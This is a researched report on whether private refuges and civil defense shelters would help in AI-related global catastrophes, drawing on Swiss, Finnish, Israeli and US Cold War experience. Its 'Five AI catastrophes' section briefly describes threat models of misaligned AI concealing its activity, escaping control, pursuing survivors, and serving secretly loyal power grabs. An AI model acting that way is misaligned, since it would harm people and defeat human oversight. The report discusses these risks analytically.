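# Do private refuges and civil defense help against AI-driven global catastrophe?

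## What a refuge must do, and which AI catastrophes are in question

A refuge is a place prepared so that the people in it survive a global catastrophe and can help with recovery. During the Cold War, governments built protected spaces for their citizens and leaders. More recently, wealthy people, including some developers of artificial intelligence (AI), have bought private ones. Their usefulness in a catastrophe that AI caused or made worse would depend mostly on the kind of threat. Thick walls, clean air and stored food can keep people alive until a temporary hazard, such as radioactive fallout or an epidemic, has passed. But a refuge would probably do little more than delay an opponent that has time to search for survivors.

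People use "bunker" and "shelter" almost interchangeably, though "bunker" is more common for the large ones that governments build (Beckstead, *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, 2015). In this report, a shelter is a protected space for riding out an attack or accident, usually for hours to weeks, and a bunker is a hardened shelter, usually underground. A refuge must also leave the people inside able to help rebuild afterward. A refuge can be a whole region or country. *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022) presents China and Western Australia as working refuges during the first two years of COVID-19.

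Civil defense means government measures to protect the general population in war or disaster, including warnings, stockpiles, evacuation, training and shelters. Continuity of government covers the plans and sites that keep a state's leadership working after an attack. The engineering may be much the same for both, but a command bunker can serve its purpose without protecting the people who live around it.

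Baum (2018) uses "global catastrophe" to mean an event that exceeds the resilience of human civilization as a whole. Some of the harms people fear from AI would not meet this definition.

### Saving lives and preventing extinction

People want refuges for different reasons, and a refuge that serves one aim can fail another. A government that digs shelters under apartment blocks wants as many citizens as possible to live through a war. Someone who proposes a sealed station for a hundred people wants to make sure that somebody survives, so that humanity has a future.

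Beckstead cites a 1979 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35 to 77% of Americans, and 20 to 40% of people on the Russian side, within 30 days. Good shelters might lower those percentages enough to save tens of millions of lives. They would do much less to reduce the risk of extinction, since on these figures very many people would survive the first month anyway. The hundred-person station would do more to prevent extinction than to save lives. It is an extremely expensive way to save lives, and Beckstead grants that the cost per life saved is unimpressive. The case for it rests on the cost per future generation allowed to exist, so only people who give future generations great weight will find it persuasive.

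Extinction would also take more than a global disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and under very different conditions, so an argument for extinction has to explain both the initial disaster and why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. They separate extinction from two other permanent losses. One is irreversible collapse, in which humans survive but can never restore a viable civilization. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which humans live on, perhaps in comfort, but have no real influence over where civilization goes and no way to regain it. A refuge might conceivably prevent extinction or collapse, but it is hard to see what it could do about disempowerment, because the people inside would be as powerless as those outside.

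### What has to go right

Beckstead treats building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilization recover when people outside could not have managed without them.

That last condition applies only when the aim is to prevent extinction or permanent collapse. A cellar that protects a family through two weeks of fallout has served its purpose, even if millions of others also survive and rebuild the country without that family's help. When the aim is to save lives, a refuge's value depends on how much better people do inside than they would have done outside. Engineers express part of this as a protection factor, the number by which a shelter or mask divides a person's exposure to radiation or airborne particles. With a protection factor of 40, a person receives one fortieth of the dose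 they would receive without protection.

People also have to get into a refuge before the harm reaches them. Beckstead warns that officials who learn of incoming missiles may not have time to reach a government bunker. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) list accessibility among the qualities of a good refuge. They also propose keeping a refuge continuously populated, so that people are already inside when an unpredictable catastrophe strikes. But their list also includes isolation and secrecy, which make a refuge harder to reach on short notice.

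Since all of the conditions must hold together, their probabilities multiply. Take a refuge with 100 places that costs $100 million. Every number in this example is invented:

- The chance that a catastrophe of the right kind happens during the refuge's working life is 10%.
- The chance that the occupants get inside in time is 50%.
- Once inside, 80% of them survive. Outside, 30% of them would have survived anyway.
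- The chance that recovery then depends on them, and that they bring it off, is 2%.

The number of lives saved depends on the gain in survival, which is 50 percentage points (80 minus 30). The expected number of extra survivors is 100 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 2.5 people, at a cost of $40 million each. The chance that the refuge prevents extinction or permanent collapse is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.0008, or one in 1,250. Of these inputs, only the last looks hopeless on its own. If the 100 people lived in the refuge all the time, the chance of being inside would rise to 100% and both results would double, but someone would have to pay them to live underground for decades.

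The example is too favorable to refuges in one respect, because it treats each number as independent of the others. A refuge may share weak points with the world around it. For example, a door controller that runs on the same software as the power grid can fail on the same day. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on living in space that considers off-world refuges, says that a resilience program must demonstrate its benefit for each threat separately, after accounting for readiness, the chance of survival once the threat arrives, shared dependencies, cost and the alternatives.

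The more serious problem is that as a catastrophe gets worse, two of the conditions change in opposite directions: people outside are less likely to be able to recover alone, but people inside are also less likely to survive. Beckstead calls a catastrophe "overkill" if it is so destructive that people in refuges die too. Beckstead's examples include runaway AI and a physics experiment that destroys the planet. In an "underkill" catastrophe, such as an earthquake or a hurricane, so many people, resources and skills remain outside that recovery does not depend on refuges.

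A refuge can make the difference between extinction and recovery only in catastrophes between underkill and overkill, and the main dispute about proposals to build refuges has been how wide that range is. Refuges can save lives in a much wider range of catastrophes. A hurricane is an underkill catastrophe, but hurricane shelters are still very valuable, so calling a catastrophe underkill is no argument against civil defense. In an overkill catastrophe, a refuge can neither save lives nor make recovery possible.

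### Five AI catastrophes

Five ways AI could be involved in a global catastrophe cover most of what people have in mind when they ask about bunkers. Whether a refuge helps depends on how much warning there is, how long the danger lasts, and whether anything pursues survivors.

An AI system might help start a nuclear war by giving commanders a false alarm or by speeding up a crisis until nobody has time to think. In the extreme case, it would gain control of the weapons. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, studied that case with an engineer and a mathematician. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* reports their conclusion that even launching all the world's 12,000-plus warheads would most likely fall short of extinction. What started the war makes little difference to people in a shelter. They may have minutes of warning, or weeks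 if a crisis builds slowly. The blast is over at once and fallout weakens over days and weeks, but smoke and dust could ruin harvests for longer than stored food lasts. Beckstead notes that shelters seldom hold more than about a year's supply. An enemy may well also target a bunker if it knows the location.

The AI industry seems to expect a cyberattack on infrastructure sooner than any other catastrophe. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at leading AI companies anticipate a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders told Curi that they expected something major within six to twelve months, although an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. There might be no warning, because the first sign may be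 the outage itself. The danger lasts until engineers restore service, which could take hours, or far longer if the attackers damage equipment or keep coming back. Because the attackers target systems, people need water, heat, medicine and some way to pay, rather than a blast door. Unless the failure is very wide and very long, this is underkill, and probably not a global catastrophe in Baum's sense.

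In an AI-assisted pandemic, people use AI to design, produce or spread a pathogen in ways they could not have managed without it, or an AI system does so itself. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from biosecurity experts that AI is lowering the expertise such misuse requires, but adds that this risk, unlike fraud and cyberattacks, has not yet produced frequent real incidents. A pathogen can spread for some time before anyone notices it, so a person may enter a refuge already infected and bring the disease inside. The danger may last for months or years. Isolation works because a virus spreads by contact and through the air and cannot seek out people in hiding. Vermeer calculates that even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. But the RAND team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%,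 and that the main obstacle to killing everyone would then be communities that cut themselves off.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes, whether or not most people die. The usual fear concerns a misaligned system, whose goals conflict with those of its developers, its users or society. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They find experts deeply divided over whether outcomes such as human extinction are plausible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, judges current capabilities still insufficient for a loss of control, though evidence for the component abilities is growing.

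An AI catastrophe might come without warning, because a capable system could conceal what it was doing. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, doubts this, arguing that preparing a coordinated worldwide attack would take too much material and movement to escape notice. Control could also be lost slowly. In what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, people rely on AI for more and more decisions until they no longer have much say, so there is no particular day on which to enter a refuge. The danger also might not end. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that once humans have lost control they will probably not get it back, so an AI would have as long as it liked to carry out its plans. It could pursue people in refuges, though whether it would depends on its goals.

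People might also use AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how advanced AI could replace all of them with systems loyal to one person or a small group, and names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as most likely to try. If the systems' loyalties were secret, the public might not learn of the plot until it succeeded. The new rulers could then stay in power indefinitely. They would have little reason to kill everyone, so extinction is not the main risk, but they might use AI surveillance to search hard for particular opponents. A refuge would then serve as a hiding place, so keeping its owner's name off the property register may matter more than building a thick roof.

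These catastrophes can also overlap. An AI system trying to eliminate humanity might first release a pathogen or start a nuclear war, and people in refuges would then face both a passing hazard and an opponent searching for them. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would have to keep operating without human support and take further action after society began to collapse, because the first attack would leave survivors. It would still have to find the people who had sealed themselves in against the pathogen.

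## Shelters for nearly everyone: Switzerland, Finland and Israel

Switzerland has, in principle, a shelter place for every resident, and Finland has one for nearly nine people in ten. Both countries built up their shelters slowly by requiring the owners of new buildings to include one. No war has tested either system. Israel's coverage is patchier, but Iranian missiles hit Israeli cities in both 2025 and 2026, and there is some record of where many of the dead were at the time.

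### The Swiss duty to build

Swiss voters, then all men, approved a civil protection clause in the constitution in 1959. A 1963 law then required fallout shelters in all new buildings, according to the online magazine Newly Swissed. Reuters' *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* (2024) reports that the country guarantees a shelter place to all nine million residents, including foreigners and refugees.

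The duty to build a shelter now applies only where a municipality is short of places, and generally to residential buildings with at least 38 rooms, which need 25 places, according to Swiss Federalism's *New brochure on population shelters*. The owner pays for construction, equipment and upkeep. Owners who do not build a shelter, perhaps because the area already has enough, instead pay a fee of 1,400 Swiss francs per place. The fees fund new public shelters and the renovation of old ones, and the cantons (the Swiss regions) hold about 880 million francs in these fees, Swissinfo reports.

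The fee is the closest figure to an official price per place, though a real shelter may cost more or less. At that rate, places for nine million people would cost 12.6 billion francs. The hypothetical 100-person refuge described earlier would cost $100 million, or $1 million per place.

Swiss shelters are largely standardized. According to the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population*, the outer shell is reinforced concrete with blast doors, and an emergency exit or escape tunnel lets people out if the building above collapses. A blower draws in outside air through a blast valve, which stops pressure waves, and through filters that remove dust and nuclear, biological and chemical agents. Stale air leaves through an overpressure valve. The pressure inside is slightly higher than outside, so air tends to leak out rather than in.

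The smallest shelters fit five people and the largest more than a thousand. Large ones have airlocks and may have a kitchen and a water supply. In an ordinary cellar, the law requires only bunk beds and dry toilets. People bring their own food and water, and the government advises keeping a week's food and nine liters of water per person at home. They may not cook in the shelter on gas or alcohol stoves, which would use up oxygen and could start a fire. The federal office considers stays of several weeks technically possible, but its current plans assume repeated stays of a few hours to a few days.

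In peacetime, families use these rooms as storerooms, workshops or playrooms. Owners must be able to clear and equip them within five days, and the authorities inspect them at least every ten years.

Many Swiss shelters are getting old. Ventilation and filter systems need replacing after 40 years, and manufacturers no longer make the units that fit the smallest shelters. Swissinfo reported on an unpublished federal plan that would therefore abolish private shelters with fewer than seven places. The federal office now says it has no plans to abolish small shelters altogether, but nobody has built new ones for years. Cantons may close a shelter if refurbishing it costs too much.

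The war in Ukraine led the government to revise its plans. In August 2025, the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (2025) set out rules under which extensions, added stories and conversions count as new buildings, so their owners must build shelter places or pay the fee. Cantons and municipalities can also require shelters in smaller residential buildings where places are short. The revised ordinance was due to take effect on January 1, 2026.

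The government also wants to modernize 200 older shelters and command posts over 15 years for 220 million francs, according to 112.ua's *Switzerland has actively undertaken the refurbishment of old bomb shelters*. That is about 1.60 francs per resident per year. Newser's *Switzerland Decides It's Time to Upgrade Civilian Bunkers* (2025), which summarizes a Washington Post report, puts the whole program at more than $1 billion, including regional spending on ventilation and filters.

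### Finland and the rest of Europe

Finland made shelters compulsory under apartment blocks and office buildings in the 1950s. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government counted them and found 50,500, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023). They have room for 4.8 million people in a country of 5.5 million. The average Finnish shelter holds about 95 people, compared with about 24 in Switzerland. Helsinki has about 900,000 places, which the City of Helsinki's *Civil defence* describes as enough for permanent residents and others who may be in the city, so the shortage must be elsewhere in the country.

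As in Switzerland, a building's owners and occupants look after its shelter, and residents bring their own food. The City of Espoo's *Civil defence* recommends keeping at least three days' supplies at home. The law gives owners 72 hours to get a shelter ready for use. IEU Monitoring (2025) reports that the interior ministry studied the records of 245 regular inspections and found a small number of shelters in too poor a state to meet this deadline. In some cases the problem was only a sewer valve that would take more than three days to repair, and the ministry often blamed negligence. The result is encouraging, but the records cover only about one shelter in 200.

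Sweden has about 64,000 shelters with seven million places. The government has never aimed to cover everyone and chose locations by analyzing threats, according to *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, a guide from Sweden's civil defense agency. Germany is behind Switzerland on shelters, according to Reuters.

As Europe has returned to shelters since 2022, Finland and Switzerland, at least, have mostly counted and repaired the ones they had and closed gaps. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Stratégie globale ouvrages de protection* puts maintenance of the existing stock first and leaves new kinds of protective structure to later phases. Countries that did not build shelters during the Cold War cannot catch up quickly by requiring them in new buildings, because that adds places only as fast as developers build. The Swiss have been adding places this way for more than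 sixty years.

### Israel's protected rooms

Israel's civil defense law of 1951 requires a shelter in every house and factory. For decades this usually meant a communal shelter. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel, and residents had to stay indoors for long periods. The following year the Home Front Command, the military body responsible for civil defense, switched its focus to protected rooms inside homes, as Ynet recounts. These rooms have reinforced walls and a blast-resistant door, and many families use them as bedrooms.

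By January 2025, 46% of residents had a protected room and another 16% had a shared shelter in their apartment block, according to Shomrim's *Shelter Failure*. About 5% relied on public shelters, and a third had no standard protection.

The change in policy makes sense given how little time people have. Israelis often get an early notice eight to ten minutes before an Iranian missile arrives, then an order to take cover about a minute and a half before it does, according to All Israel News' *Why have 24 people died in the Iranian missile attacks*. The State Comptroller of Israel, who audits the government, describes a system planned for stays of ten minutes to several hours.

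### Who died in 2025 and 2026

Over 12 days in June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel. Fabian (2025), in *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting*, reported 28 deaths. Hospitals took in 3,238 people, 23 with serious injuries and 2,933 with light ones. The State Comptroller of Israel's later *Compilation of Reports on Government Bodies' Handling of Emergency Situations* (2026) gives higher counts of 33 civilian deaths and about 3,500 injuries.

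The first 14 people to die, and everyone seriously injured by then, had been outside shelters, according to Home Front Command figures in The Times of Israel's *All 14 people killed were not in bomb shelters* (2025). When the toll reached 24, the Home Front Command knew of only two people who had died inside a protected room, The Christian Post reported in *100 Israelis wounded as death toll climbs to 24 after Iran attack*. The breakdown doesn't cover later deaths, including those of four people killed in a strike on Be'er Sheva about a week later.

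Both of those deaths happened in Petah Tikva, near Tel Aviv, when a missile carrying hundreds of kilograms of explosive hit their protected room directly. Engineers design these rooms to stop fragments and blast from a nearby explosion, not a direct hit. Israel National News reported that people in the protected rooms on the floors above and below were unharmed. Another person on a floor above, who was probably not in a protected room, died. This is better evidence than the national totals because it compares people in the same building, hit by the same missile.

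When a missile hit a family home in Tamra, in northern Israel, one daughter survived in the protected room on the second floor and four relatives who had stayed on the third floor died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran Missile Strikes on Israeli Civilians Likely War Crimes* (2025). The missile exploded on the roof, so being farther from the blast may also have helped the daughter survive.

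In the second war, from February 28 to early April 2026, Ynet (2026) counted 22 people killed in Israel by direct missile and rocket strikes. An 82-year-old man died months later of wounds from a missile strike, The Jerusalem Post reported. Some of the 22 were at work or in their apartments, and two were still trying to reach shelter when rockets hit. Nobody seems to have published a full breakdown by location.

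The worst strike of that war hit a synagogue and its public shelter in Beit Shemesh, killing nine people. Several of them were reportedly inside the shelter or on their way to it, according to the civilian casualty monitor Airwars (2026). Haaretz's *Probe finds synagogue bomb shelter hit by Iranian missile met safety standards* (2026) reports the military's initial finding that most of the people inside survived. So a shelter that meets safety standards may not protect everyone inside.

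Getting to a shelter can be dangerous too. By March 11, 2026, Israel's ambulance service, Magen David Adom, had treated 589 people hurt on their way to protected areas, compared with 167 dead and injured from missile fire, according to its *MDA Casualty Summary*. Ynet's list includes at least five people who died while heading for or looking for a protected space, among them a 102-year-old man who fell and a 17-year-old girl hit by a car while crossing a road. Every alert sends many people running, and very few of them are near a missile when it lands. A protected room inside the home avoids much of this risk.

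### What the casualty figures can show

Twenty-two people died outside protected rooms and two died inside, but how much safer the rooms were depends on how many people near the impacts were inside, and nobody has published that figure. If half were inside, the risk of death was 11 times as high outside. If two-thirds were inside, it was 22 times as high, and if only one in ten were, it was about 1.2 times as high. The larger ratios are more plausible because about two-thirds of Israelis have some standard protection and most had minutes of warning, but none of these ratios has been measured.

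Some of the difference may also come from the buildings, because people without protected rooms tend to live in older houses, which may collapse more easily whether or not anyone takes cover. And only eight missiles caused all the civilian deaths of June 2025, according to the Alma Research and Education Center's *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front*, so one more direct hit on a crowded shelter could have changed the figures a great deal.

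Air defense probably did more than protected rooms to keep the death toll low. The Alma center puts the 2025 missile interception rate at 86%, and Fabian puts it at about 90%. If those figures are right, roughly seven to ten times as many dangerous missiles would have got through without interception. Protected rooms reduced the harm from the few that did get through. A country with Israel's shelters but without its air defenses should expect far more direct hits, which these rooms cannot withstand.

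The lower daily death toll in 2026 also does not show that shelters had improved. The Times of Israel reported in *Home Front Command says no plans to ease war guidelines* that Iran's fire fell from about 90 missiles on the first day to around 10 to 15 a day, usually in salvos of one to three. Small salvos are presumably easier to intercept.

Still, the evidence indicates that protected rooms save many lives when a large missile lands nearby, perhaps even one floor away from the impact.

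### Who has no shelter

About 3.2 million residents of Israel, 33.6% of the population, had no standard protection in January 2025, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Protection and Shelters in Local Authorities* (2025). JNS's *After over 27000 projectiles Israeli authorities seek to improve protection gaps* links the shortfall to homes built before the protected-room rule. The figure was 28% in 2018. The Home Front Command attributes the increase to better data, since the earlier survey had overestimated how many people could rely on shared shelters, though some newspapers have reported it as a worsening.

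Some of the 3.2 million live near a public shelter, which helps only if they can reach it in time. Givatayim, a wealthy city next to Tel Aviv, planned to send its 10,163 unprotected residents to 22 public shelters and underground car parks with room for about 10,500. But the city had not measured how far people lived from these sites, so it could not know how many would reach one before a missile hit.

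Maintenance is another weakness. About 12% of Israel's public shelters were unfit to stay in. The comptroller's staff inspected 26 public shelters in four local authorities and found blocked escape hatches, missing electricity and one flooded shelter. Social exclusion can also limit access. A member of the Ethiopian community in Jerusalem complained that ultra-Orthodox extremists had kept several families out of a shelter, according to Ynet's *State Comptroller's report during Iran war*.

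The shortage is worst in Arab towns. Arab citizens are about a fifth of Israel's population, but only 37 of its 11,775 public shelters are in Arab municipalities, and eight of those are unusable. Adalah's *Less Than 1% of Israel’s Bomb Shelters are located in Arab Towns* estimates that 41% of Arab citizens lack adequate protection, and The Jewish Independent gives a figure of 50% for non-Jewish Israelis. In Bi'ina, a town in the north, the comptroller found that 77% of residents lacked adequate protection.

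Tamra has 37,000 residents and no public shelter, while Safed, a Jewish city of similar size, has 138, according to an article in the Airwars archive. Even 138 may be too few or in the wrong places, since a charity that raises money for shelters in Safed told The Jerusalem Post that half the city has no access to one (*When sirens sound, millions of Israelis still have nowhere safe to go*).

Planning law accounts for part of the difference. The planning-rights group Bimkom (2025) explains that many Arab towns lack the detailed plans residents need to get building permits, so people build without permits. The law does not allow a protected room in a house built that way. Because the shelter requirement works through new legal construction, it misses people who cannot get permits.

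Bedouin communities in the Negev desert are even worse off. About 165,000 people live there in unauthorized buildings, and before October 2023 they had no protection. By January 2025 the area had about 135 small portable shelters and 64 barriers filled with earth or sand. Recognized Bedouin towns are little better protected. Rahat has about 80,000 residents and no standard public shelters, while Kiryat Gat, a city of the same size and closer to Gaza, has more than 100, according to the Negev Coexistence Forum (2026).

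Even money the Israeli government promised has been slow to arrive. The cabinet's plan for protecting the north called for 3 billion shekels between 2019 and 2024. The Home Front Command received 1.4 billion, most of it after the war had begun, and had spent about half of that. In Ashkelon, a city near Gaza, the housing ministry had 50 million shekels in 2023 for grants and loans toward protected rooms, but only one resident had received a grant by September 2024.

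### What these shelters would do in an AI catastrophe

If an AI system helped start a war, or people used one to plan the strikes, a concrete room would work as it did in Petah Tikva. These shelters suit attacks that last hours or days, with pauses in which people can go out for food and medicine. Swiss and Finnish shelters would also protect against fallout, although people might have to stay inside much longer without a break.

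It is harder to judge how well shelters would protect people from autonomous drones. Iran launched about 1,000 drones in June 2025, but only one hit a populated area, and nobody was hurt. That is strong evidence that Israel's air defenses work, but the attack hardly tested its shelters. A room that withstands a large missile exploding next door should also withstand the charge on a small drone. But a ballistic missile comes down once, at a time that radar can predict. Drones are slower and harder to track, and a swarm could wait outside or keep coming back. People might then have to stay for days in rooms that Israel designed for stays of a few hours.

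Readiness could matter more than wall thickness if an AI-driven crisis moved fast. Israelis can use their protected rooms at once, while Swiss owners have five days to prepare their shelters and Finnish owners have three. A Swiss family could take cover sooner in a shelter still used for storage, and the concrete would protect them, but they might have no beds, toilet or working ventilation. A cyberattack could also knock out the phone alerts that warn Israelis early.

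A shelter's filters could keep out an airborne pathogen until the filters, the food or the power for the blower ran out. Households that follow official advice would have enough food for three days in Finland to a week in Switzerland, far too little for a pandemic. The filters also clean only the air coming in from outside, so they would do little to protect 50 people sharing a cellar with one infected neighbor. Most families would probably be safer staying at home.

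Shared shelters would be poor hiding places in a takeover. Swiss cantons and municipalities plan which residents go to which shelter, and Swedish shelters have signs outside. An AI system or a new ruler with access to the state's records could use them to find the shelters.

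## American fallout shelters and a nuclear war set off by AI

Switzerland and Finland required builders to put shelters in new buildings. The United States tried the cheaper approach of looking for shelter space in existing buildings. It found space for most of its people, stocked about a fifth of the places it needed, and then stopped buying supplies.

### The Berlin crisis and the search for space

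Congress refused to pay for shelters throughout the 1950s. In 1951 President Truman's civil defense agency asked for $403 million, more than half of it for shelters, and received $31.75 million, according to Blanchard's *American Civil Defense 1945* (1986). After the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953, the agency's director decided that the cities were doomed and that people should evacuate rather than shelter there. The next year an American test showed that fallout, the radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion, could be deadly over thousands of square miles, so evacuees would need shelter too. One plan was to dig trenches beside the highways and cover them with tarpaper. In 1957 the agency proposed a $32 billion national shelter system and an advisory panel proposed a $25 billion one, but President Eisenhower accepted neither.

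In May 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that shelters could not deter an attack but were worth having as insurance against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accidental war. This is also the best argument for shelters as protection against a nuclear war started by an AI error. By July the Soviet Union was threatening to end Western access to Berlin, and Kennedy promised in a speech to let every citizen know how to protect his family. The speech set off what American Heritage describes as a national craze for fallout shelters. Congress approved the full $207.6 million Kennedy requested, the most it gave civil defense in any year from 1951 to 1980.

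In *How You Can Survive Fallout*, published in Life magazine that September, Kennedy (1961) promised a survey of all public buildings that might serve as fallout shelters, and signs on those with adequate room for at least 50 people. Engineering firms did the survey under Army and Navy supervision, according to the official history *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981). At first, a building needed a protection factor of at least 100 and 10 square feet of floor per person to qualify. Local authorities then stocked the shelters with food, water containers, medical kits and radiation meters.

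### Whether to let the neighbors in

Families who built their own shelters had to decide what to do if the neighbors came to the door. In August 1961, Time magazine's article "Gun Thy Neighbor?" described owners who meant to keep others out. According to America (2023), almost all the clergy in the article were uneasy about this, and one minister said that a strict Christian would give up their place in the shelter.

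McHugh (1961), a Jesuit priest who had taught ethics, argued in the Catholic magazine America that a family could keep others out of its fallout shelter, by force if necessary. He reasoned that requiring the family to let them in would mean loving one's neighbor more than oneself. The evangelist Billy Graham criticized the essay, and the monk and writer Thomas Merton condemned its mentality of "every man for himself."

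The self-defense argument works best when one more person would use up the air or water that the people inside need to live. It is much weaker when there is room to spare, since a neighbor looking for shelter isn't attacking anyone. It also leaves out that the town could have built one large shelter instead of many small ones.

In a note to its reprint of McHugh's essay, the magazine reports that historians such as Arthur Schlesinger credited the essay with turning Kennedy from backyard shelters toward public buildings. But the essay appeared on September 30, and Kennedy's letter about surveying public buildings is dated September 7, so the essay played a smaller role at most.

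### A cheap system that Congress would not finish

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy asked whether Miami could be evacuated. Steuart Pittman, who ran civil defense at the Pentagon, answered that there were no reliable plans for it. After the crisis the government lowered the protection factor required of shelters from 100 to 40, which more than doubled the available space.

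By mid-1967 surveyors had found shelter space for 160.2 million people, and signs marked 92.7 million of those spaces. The supplies would have been enough for 47.1 million people for 14 days. Planners wanted 240 million spaces for an expected population of 210 million, because people are in different places by day and by night. Many of the spaces were in downtown office buildings, too far from where people slept.

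To fill the gaps, Kennedy wanted to pay schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions up to $25 for each new shelter space. An initially skeptical House subcommittee endorsed the bill after six weeks of hearings in 1963, and the House passed it. Senator Henry Jackson would not advance it without a clear sign of support from President Johnson. According to Blanchard, Pittman telephoned the White House from outside the hearing room but did not get an answer before he had to go in. The bill died, and Pittman resigned that month.

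Annual appropriations for civil defense fell to about $60 million by 1969. From 1962 to 1970, they totaled about $1 billion, or 0.19% of what Congress gave the military.

The full fallout system would have cost the federal government an estimated $2.35 billion. That is about $10 a place, or very roughly $100 in today's money. Swiss owners who don't build a shelter place pay 1,400 francs instead. Officials calculated that in a heavy attack 65.7 million Americans would survive without protection and the full system would save another 48.5 million. If they were right, the system would have cost about $48 for each life saved if war came. With a one in a hundred chance of war, the expected cost would have been about $4,800 per life. Even if the officials were too optimistic by a factor of ten, few government programs save lives at so low a cost.

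No one could test estimates of how many lives American civil defense would save in a nuclear war, and the official ones may well have been too optimistic. In 1971 government auditors reported an official calculation that existing shelters could save 18 to 30 million of the 104 million people who would otherwise die. Eight years later Bardyl Tirana, who had run the program, thought that thirty years of civil defense might add six to eight million survivors, mainly because people had learned something about fallout.

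So cost per life does not explain why the program failed. Yoshpe mostly blames indifferent presidents and Congresses, and Blanchard also regards the main obstacles as political. But the politicians faced a real difficulty, because hydrogen bombs had made fallout shelters nearly useless in the cities an enemy was most likely to hit. Adding blast shelters in 100 cities would have raised the cost eightfold, to $18.75 billion, and in 1957 the Soviet Union had tested a missile that could arrive before many people reached them. Surveys found that most Americans favored civil defense but overestimated how much of it there was, so they hardly pressed for more. Opponents were few but influential, and some thought shelters would make war more likely.

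In 1975 the Defense Department again began planning to evacuate cities during a crisis, and by 1977 nearly every state was working on plans. The plans depended on days of warning and a president willing to order evacuation while peace was still possible. Albert Thomas, the congressman who cut the shelter budgets in the 1960s, had doubted that a city the size of Washington could be evacuated in less than two weeks. By the mid-1980s the federal government had dropped evacuation too, and civil defense had turned mostly to floods, storms and other peacetime disasters.

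### How a fallout shelter works

Fallout is dangerous mainly because it gives off gamma rays, which pass through clothing and thin walls. Heavy material and distance weaken the rays. A basement under a large building offers both, which is why an ordinary office block could qualify as a shelter.

The radiation also fades quickly. A standard approximation is that the dose rate falls as time to the power of minus 1.2:

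R(t) = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

Here t is the number of hours since the explosion and R₁ is the dose rate at one hour. Since 7^(−1.2) is about 0.1, the rate drops roughly tenfold each time t increases sevenfold. Integrating the rate gives a total dose between one hour and time t of 5 × R₁ × (1 − t^(−0.2)).

Suppose that the rate is 1,000 roentgens an hour at one hour, which is very heavy fallout. (The roentgen is an old unit of gamma-ray exposure. Around 400 or 450 within a few days would kill about half of the people exposed if they had no treatment.)

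| Time since explosion | Rate outside, per hour | Total outside since hour one | Total with a protection factor of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 hours | about 100 | 1,600 | 40 |
| 2 days | about 10 | 2,700 | 68 |
| 2 weeks | about 1 | 3,400 | 86 |

Someone in the open receives several times a fatal dose, while someone in the shelter receives about 86 roentgens over two weeks, which would make few people seriously ill but raises the risk of cancer later. With a protection factor of 100, the dose would be 34 roentgens. The government's decision to accept a protection factor of 40 allowed in two and a half times as much radiation in return for twice as many places, and in this example nearly everyone would still live. The lower standard would have been a worse choice where fallout was five times as heavy, because the dose inside would then be 430 roentgens.

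Almost half of the two-week dose accumulates by the seventh hour, so reaching shelter early matters a great deal. The example assumes that the fallout is on the ground after one hour. Farther downwind, it may take many hours to arrive, which gives people more time to get inside.

The arithmetic also shows how long supplies need to last. Finnish households that follow official advice have food for three days. If they then left the shelter and stayed outdoors, they would receive about 560 more roentgens by the end of the second week. A Swiss family that left after a week would receive about 230 by then. But neither household has to leave for good. Half an hour outside to fetch food on the third day would add about three roentgens, so a short trip is far better than going hungry or walking to the next town.

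Sharing a shelter for only the first two days could have eased the quarrel over whether owners should let neighbors in. An ordinary house basement might have a protection factor of about 10, which in this example means an exposure of 340 roentgens over two weeks, enough to kill many people. A neighbor who spent the first two days in a good shelter and the rest in that basement would receive about 140 roentgens. An owner with enough air and floor space for two crowded days could save the neighbors' lives without feeding them for two weeks.

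Fallout shelters don't help near the explosion, where a building with a protection factor of 100 can still collapse in the blast or burn afterward. They save people downwind, sometimes hundreds of miles away, whose houses are undamaged and who might see no reason to go down to the basement.

### The 1979 estimates

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, collected the government's casualty estimates and added some of the office's own. Estimates for an all-out attack ranged from 70 to 160 million American deaths. If the Soviet Union attacked only missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases, the estimates ranged from less than 1% of the population to 11%, or about 20 million people at worst. An attack on oil refineries with ten missiles, each carrying several warheads, would kill about five million.

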